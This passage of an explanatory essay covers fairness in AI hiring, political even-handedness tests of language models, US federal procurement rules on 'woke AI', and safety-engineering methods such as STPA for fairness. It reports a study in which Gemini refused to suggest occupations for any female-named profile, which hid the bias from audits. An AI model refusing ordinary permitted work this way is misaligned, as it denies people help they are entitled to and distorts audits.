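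Suppose the averages along the race direction are 8 for one group and 4 for the other. The method sets every résumé's value to 6, the midpoint, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. In the four open models where this was tried, the gaps fell below 2.5 points and usually below 1. It worked even when the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. Scores on a standard exam of language models' general ability fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

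This result is promising but has practical limits. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so an employer who rents a closed model has to rely on the developer to make the edit. The tests covered only Black and white candidates, and men and women, mostly without detailed job descriptions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The edit also suits only some uses. A model that screens résumés doesn't need to consider race or sex, but one that answers questions about religious dress at work or the military draft has to tell groups apart. A developer could apply the edit for hiring and leave it off for legal advice, but someone would then have to specify the task, and a general-purpose model often has to work that out from the request.

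Equal interview rates don't show that a model chooses well, since some models look fair only because they can't tell candidates apart. Webster tested for this, partly with keyword-stuffed résumés, and argues that every audit should check competence as well as bias. He also describes a study by Gelling and others in which Gemini refused to suggest occupations for any profile with a female name. Because women got no recommendations, an auditor would find no biased recommendations for them in that data.

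### Even-handedness in politics

People also want language models to be fair to political opinions, and the stakeholders here include governments and parties as well as users. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic tries to achieve this by telling Claude, in its standing instructions, to avoid unsolicited political opinions. In training, it also rewards answers that fit certain traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Businesses that build their own products on Claude may configure it differently.

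To score the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. One request in a pair might ask for a persuasive essay supporting the Democrats' health policy, and the other for an essay supporting the Republicans'. A grading model then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether each acknowledged the other side, and whether either was a refusal.

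| | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%. Counting refusals separately is sensible, because a model that refused every request would treat both sides alike.

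Anthropic had a conflict of interest in grading its competitors with its own model, so it had GPT-5 grade some of the answers too. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The scores are therefore consistent, but both models could be wrong about balance in the same way. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was neutral and polite but didn't do what the user had asked.

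Equal treatment of viewpoints can also conflict with accuracy. The graders check whether both answers give similarly strong evidence, but on some factual questions one side has much better evidence, and two equally convincing essays would mislead some readers. Statistical parity can conflict with accuracy in the same way when base rates differ. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate as well as balanced, but this score measures only balance.

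OpenAI's test, from October 2025, checks each answer separately for five faults: expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying a user's political slant, and refusing without good reason. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI found GPT-5 less biased on this test than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's comparison put GPT-5 behind four competitors. Both findings can be true, because one compares GPT-5 with its predecessors and the other with its rivals, and the companies don't measure quite the same thing. Anthropic writes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

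Results for newer models are just as mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like its earlier models on bias. In September, it described Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests, which include tests for bias, as mixed compared with Mythos 5's.

A *Washington Post* analysis, as reported by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), found much less balance. GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but never right-leaning arguments alone. This doesn't necessarily contradict the high scores for even-handedness, because a model could write equally good essays for either side on request and still lean left when a user asks an open question. People who worry about censorship will care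 more about the essays than those who worry about influence on voters, who will focus on the open question.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

The US government has made political neutrality a condition of selling it language models. In July 2025, President Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14319*, called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI. The order, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two principles for models that agencies buy:

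- Truth-seeking: models should give truthful answers to factual questions, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: models should be nonpartisan and should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order applies only to federal purchasing. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. But a developer that sells one model to everybody may find it easier to change the model for all its customers than to make a separate version for the government.

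In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the principles. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that vendors must measure and disclose political bias in their models. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a bigger concern than usual here because vendors can choose among tests that give very different results.

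The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then tried to write the principles into its contracts. Suppliers objected, and the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, argued that the standards were vague and that nobody can promise perfect accuracy because language models produce probable answers. It asked that the contracts require commercially reasonable efforts instead.

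It got most of what it wanted. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the version issued at the end of September 2026 drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factually, and must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time.

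Critics welcomed the shorter clause but still distrust it. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use the phrase to exclude companies whose answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause still leaves some room for political pressure, though less than the original did.

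The GSA's clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. A day later, the Pentagon issued its own guidance, described in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon supplies contract templates based on the original two principles and describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory. Its buyers may adapt the wording to each purchase, so a company could face different tests of neutrality from different parts of the same government.

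The order also turns some disputes about fairness into disputes about bias. Nearly anyone would say Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis were wrong, and a rule about historical accuracy would forbid them. But if a model recommends recruiting more Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, its answer is correct on the test by Wang and colleagues, yet a federal buyer could treat it as ideological. A developer can avoid taking sides by having the model set out the arguments, as Anthropic tries to do. That works for a conversation, but not for an employer who has asked the model for a shortlist.

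## What could make a system safe if no definition is enough?

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants have long dealt with systems that cause harm even though every part works as specified. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2019) describes safety as an emergent property, meaning it arises from how a system's parts interact, so nobody can find it by inspecting the parts one at a time. Thomas (2016) gives the example of the battery fires on Boeing's 787, where the software met all its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. The software shut down various electronics, including ventilation, and smoke then had no way out of the cabin.

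In Leveson's approach, people make a system safe by constraining its parts and their interactions, and enforcing those constraints. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) extends this approach to fairness. A fairness formula constrains only one part of the system, the model.

Suppose a lender's model satisfies equal opportunity by approving 90% of the people who would repay in each of two groups. If each group has 1,000 such people, the model wrongly refuses 100 in each. Refused applicants can phone a loan officer, and the officers correct half of the mistakes that callers report. In group A, 60 of the wrongly refused people call, but in group B only 20 do, perhaps because more of them are at work when the phone line is open. The officers approve 30 of the callers in group A and 10 in group B, so 70 people in group A and 90 in group B are still wrongly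 refused. The outcome is unequal even though the model satisfies equal opportunity and the officers treat all callers alike.

Not all unfairness is emergent. The health score that predicted cost instead of illness was itself seriously flawed. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) point out in *From Silos to Systems* that the comparison with aircraft is also limited. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about which outcomes of an AI system are harmful.

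### Choosing when neither option is better

Dobbe and his co-authors argue that mathematics can't settle some of these disagreements because the options are "on a par", a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she defends the idea and considers a choice between careers in accounting and skydiving. Suppose neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in accounting would make it the better choice. But the extra money may not settle the matter, in which case the careers were not equal either.

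The same test works for fairness policies. Suppose a lender's advisers think that neither error-rate balance nor predictive parity is better. Someone then finds a way to implement error-rate balance that wrongly refuses five fewer people a year. If the advisers still can't say that error-rate balance is better, they didn't regard the two policies as equal.

Chang also has to show that such options are comparable at all. She argues this in *Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post, using artists as the example. Michelangelo was plainly more creative than a very bad composer. That composer could be improved in tiny steps until he is as good as Mozart. If no tiny step can make two comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this resembles an old puzzle about sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap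 into something else, but removing enough grains does. Apparent parity may only be vagueness about what "better" means.

A rival view is that one policy is better, but nobody knows which. Uncertainty can explain why a small improvement to one option doesn't settle a choice. If two sealed boxes contain unknown sums and someone adds a pound to one, you still don't know which holds more. Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, argues that her cases don't involve ignorance. Her opponents can reply that someone may know every fact about two careers without knowing how much each fact matters.

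The uncertainty view has the practical advantage of suggesting a method. Suppose a lender is 60% confident that fairness requires error-rate balance and 40% confident that it requires predictive parity, but thinks that wrongly rejecting predictive parity would be three times as serious as wrongly rejecting error-rate balance. Choosing error-rate balance has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for predictive parity, so the lender should choose predictive parity. But other stakeholders would choose different numbers, and no experiment can show whose are right. Some researchers hope to learn people's values from their behaviour. Dobbe and colleagues reply that there may be too little behaviour to observe, and that collecting more data may require surveillance.

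Their argument has a gap. Chang developed parity for a single person weighing options, while they apply it to groups of stakeholders. A claimant who is sure that error-rate balance is better and a caseworker who is sure that it's worse disagree with each other, but neither thinks the options are on a par. The practical conclusion still holds, because a disagreement that evidence can't settle also needs a decision and someone accountable for it. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020), in an earlier version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, offered parity as a lens without claiming it was the superior philosophical position.

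Whether one definition of fairness is better than another, or the two are on a par, matters when a regulator decides whether to impose one everywhere. Two towns can reasonably choose different definitions if the two are on a par, but if one is better, at least one of the towns is making a mistake. Some choices aren't hard. A hospital that ignores cancers in one group to close a gap between groups has chosen badly, and shouldn't be able to defend itself by calling the choice political.

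### Drawing the boundary too tightly

People have to decide what belongs to a system before they can constrain it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as courts and employment, and that treating it as a property of the tools inside them is a category error. One of the five traps they name, the "framing trap", is leaving out part of the system in which fairness has to hold.

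Their example is a risk score with a guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some limit if the court uses the recommended thresholds. The guarantee may fail if judges follow the recommendations more often for one group than for another, as Kentucky's judges did.

A dispute over Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, was partly about where to draw this boundary. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. People of colour made up 40% of the members the software wrongly matched, a disproportionate share. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a risky task. A higher threshold would reduce false matches, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible when a police force leaves the setting low. Dobbe and colleagues argue that a number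 alone isn't enough to resolve such questions.

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a machine's specification from what people require of the world once the machine is in it. For example, software might allocate police officers fairly between neighbourhoods, but if encounters with the police are more dangerous for minorities, the resulting harm can still be distributed unfairly. The specification is enough only if its assumptions about the world are true.

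The other four traps that Selbst and colleagues name are:

- Portability: reusing a tool where its assumptions no longer hold. Even two courts may have different concerns about fairness.
- Formalism: expecting a formula to capture a concept that also depends on procedure and context, and that people can contest.
- Ripple effect: overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
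- Solutionism: assuming that the best answer involves technology.

The boundary of a system can always be drawn wider, since a lender's results also depend on wages, schools and housing. Safety engineers include the parts over which the people responsible have some control, so they would include the opening hours of the lender's phone line but not its applicants' working hours. This rule keeps the analysis manageable, but it also lets an organisation exclude a problem by declining to take control of it.

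### Working through a loan office

Hazard analysis is a way to look for trouble before it happens. Leveson and Thomas set out one widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in the *STPA Handbook*, which also covers emergent properties other than safety. The lender could use it as follows:

1. Name the losses. A creditworthy applicant goes without a loan, a borrower takes on a debt she can't repay, or people in one group stop applying.
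2. Name the hazardous states, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. For example, the lender may be using outdated income records, or may leave more wrong refusals uncorrected in one group than in another.
3. Map the controls and the information that comes back. A credit manager sets the cut-off score and sees who repays, but she learns nothing about how refused applicants would have done. Loan officers can overturn a refusal, but they hear only from people who call.
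4. Ask how each control could be unsafe. Someone might fail to act, take the wrong action, act too early or too late, or stop too soon.
5. Work out why that might happen, and write a requirement to prevent it.

| Control | How it could fail | Possible cause | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer overturns wrong refusals | Misses people who never call | Phoning is the only way to ask | Send all refused applicants the data used and a form for correcting it |
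| Officer reviews a file | Confirms the refusal without really reading it | Too many files each day | Limit the number of files and record the time spent |
| Manager sets the cut-off | Keeps the old cut-off after a model update | Nobody tells her about updates | Retest before any update goes live |
| Manager suspends the model | Acts months too late | She waits for repayment data | Recheck a random sample of refusals by hand every month |

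If the form led 60 of the wrongly refused people in each group to respond, and officers still corrected half of those mistakes, 70 in each group would be left without a loan. The lender would have closed the gap without changing the model. It would still have to check that this had happened, because a form might deter people who struggle to read it.

### Testing the method on real hiring

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts an older form of hazard analysis to fairness. Analysts map a process, list what could make it unfair, rate each hazard by impact and likelihood, and propose a change for each. They also record differences in treatment that they consider justified, so that others can challenge those judgments.

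The researchers applied the method to recruitment at an international machinery manufacturer and at a new school within a Swiss university. They reconstructed each process from interviews with human resources managers, who then corrected the reconstruction. Two analysts searched for hazards separately and then compared their findings.

| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 2,000 | About 150 |
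| Managers and specialists interviewed | 1 | 2 |
| Hazards found | 15 | 14 |
| Hazards both analysts found separately | 7 | 6 |
| Share of the process affected | About 27% | About 17% |

Most of the hazards had nothing to do with AI. They included job descriptions written to suit a favoured candidate, tired reviewers, and senior committee members who dominate discussion. One AI hazard was new to this kind of list. Candidates may have an advantage if they practise with the same language model the school uses to write its interview questions. Eight of the eleven hazard categories appeared in both organisations.

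The managers agreed that most of the hazards were realistic but did not accept every remedy. The manufacturer's representative called the risk that a CV's layout would influence reviewers "super realistic", but rejected a standard application form because the company prefers a personal approach. The school's staff rejected the claim that nobody oversaw the process, because one of them already did. They also pointed out that the analysts' diagram had missed arrangements outside the official procedure.

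The analysts agreed on fewer than half of the hazards before their discussion, so a single analyst would have missed several. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two searches, and the same calculation gives an estimate of about 17 hazards in each organisation. This calculation assumes that the analysts searched independently and that all hazards were equally easy to spot. The true number is probably higher, because two people trained in the same method are likely to overlook the same things.

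This study shows that the method can find plausible problems in a real organisation, but not that it makes hiring fairer, because neither organisation tested how the proposed changes affected hiring decisions. No job applicants took part, and some of the method's designers carried out the research.

A related method, PHASE, adapts STPA to AI. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon developed it using three systems: an early warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. PHASE adds losses such as reduced privacy or creativity to the usual injuries and costs. It also allows a component's role to change. For example, an alert that advises doctors becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. Analysts also consider what happens when an update changes what a model can do, which is seldom necessary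 in traditional STPA.

In the sepsis case, a model could pass an audit for accuracy and fairness, but a doctor who trusted it too much or misunderstood an alert could still make the wrong diagnosis. The analysis traces that harm to missing data, a weakness in the model or the doctor's misunderstanding, and each needs a different remedy. Like the evidence for fairness hazard analysis, the evidence for PHASE comes from a few cases and doesn't measure whether harm fell.

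### Alarms, stops and appeals

Hazard analysis happens mostly in advance, so an organisation also needs ways to notice and correct what it missed. One way is to use several fairness metrics as alarms. US employment law already treats the four-fifths rule roughly like this, since failing it only starts an inquiry, as Selbst and colleagues point out.

Using fairness metrics as alarms avoids one difficulty with formulas, because the lender doesn't have to satisfy every metric at once. But an alarm set to exact equality on both predictive parity and error-rate balance would sound almost constantly when base rates differ. The lender therefore has to choose tolerances or watch for changes from the usual pattern. It also has to calculate the metrics separately for each decision process, because totals can hide a gap, as they did in the pooled hiring audit.

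People start to ignore alarms when there are too many. If five independent metrics each have a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, there will be at least one false alarm in 23% of months. Requiring the same metric to exceed its limit two months in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 1% for any two consecutive months, but it delays the response to a real problem.

Outcome monitoring tracks what finally happens to people, and it protects them only if someone has the power to stop the system, as Amsterdam's alderman did. It can be slow. In the loan example, 7% of would-be repayers in group A and 9% in group B end up without a loan. The lender would need outcomes for about 1,400 would-be repayers in each group to distinguish this gap from chance with the usual statistical test. By then, 28 more of them in group B than in group A would have been left without a loan. Quicker warning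 signs, such as officers spending less time on each file, can help if the lender decides in advance how to respond to them.

An appeal can correct a mistake about one person without waiting for a pattern to emerge or for people to agree on a formula. Many job seekers in the survey by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt also wanted this. But appeals help only those who use them, and in the loan office they created the gap between the groups. Checking a random sample of all refusals would reach people who don't complain. Redress should also repair the damage, for instance by reopening the loan offer and removing any mark the refusal left on the applicant's credit record.

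Dobbe and colleagues distinguish "voice", the ability to object and be heard, from "exit", the ability to leave. Someone refused by one lender can try another, but a benefits claimant has nowhere else to go, so the benefits office has a stronger duty to listen. Kulynych and colleagues propose technologies that let affected people intervene from outside when an organisation won't cooperate, and credit scoring is one of their case studies. These technologies give people some power against an unwilling lender, but people shouldn't have to correct it themselves.

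### Leaving the tool unbuilt

If stakeholders can't agree and the objections persist, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to be able to choose not to design the system. Developers can't use a fairness formula to decide when to do that, because a system can satisfy the formula and still do harm. Kulynych and colleagues note that a facial recognition system that works equally well for every skin colour may still take away everyone's privacy. Similarly, if the available housing is unsafe, software that distributes it fairly still puts people in danger.

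However, rejecting a tool leaves some other process in place. Dobbe and colleagues consider it an open question whether refusal can produce a fairer society without other kinds of feedback. The same hazard analysis should therefore cover the existing process, as it did in the two hiring offices, where most of the problems came from people and procedures.

As a middle course, the lender could let its software approve loans but not refuse them, and have officers decide the remaining cases. An officer would then look at every file before a loan was refused. This would take more staff time, and one group might still get quicker decisions than the other. The lender would also have to check that the software wasn't approving loans people couldn't repay.

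### What the extra controls cost

All of this takes time and expertise, as Rismani and her co-authors acknowledge about PHASE. For an earlier study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who managed the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. The interviews suggested that safety engineering could give their work a useful structure, but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. A small charity can't afford everything an aircraft manufacturer does, but it could still identify the worst losses the tool could cause, check a few refusals by hand and decide who can switch the tool off.

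Enforcement is a bigger problem, because a company can write an excellent list of hazards and change nothing. A manager whose bonus depends on how many loans are made may hesitate to suspend the model. Dobbe and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems need democratic oversight that can impose changes, but their framework doesn't give anyone that power. A regulator would have to require the analysis, see the results and be able to penalise a lender that ignores them.

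These methods also need thresholds. In the risk matrix that Broccia and colleagues use, a hazard with moderate impact counts as medium risk if it is "possible" and medium-high if it is "likely". Someone still has to decide where "possible" ends and "likely" begins, even if the words look less arbitrary than a limit of five percentage points. The researchers have not yet tested how reliably analysts make that decision. A rule for suspending a model needs a limit too, and choosing it raises the same disagreements about fairness as choosing a formula.

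That is a good reason to keep formal definitions as one control among several. A formula can reveal patterns that interviews miss, since no loan officer would notice a two-point gap from her own files. Outsiders can calculate it without relying on the organisation's account of itself, as ProPublica's reporters did with COMPAS. It can also show whether a safeguard worked, which the studies of hazard analysis have yet to establish. The lender should apply its formula to the model's decisions and again to the final ones. The first calculation would show no gap and the second would show 70 people against 90, so the lender would know to check its phone line before retraining the model.
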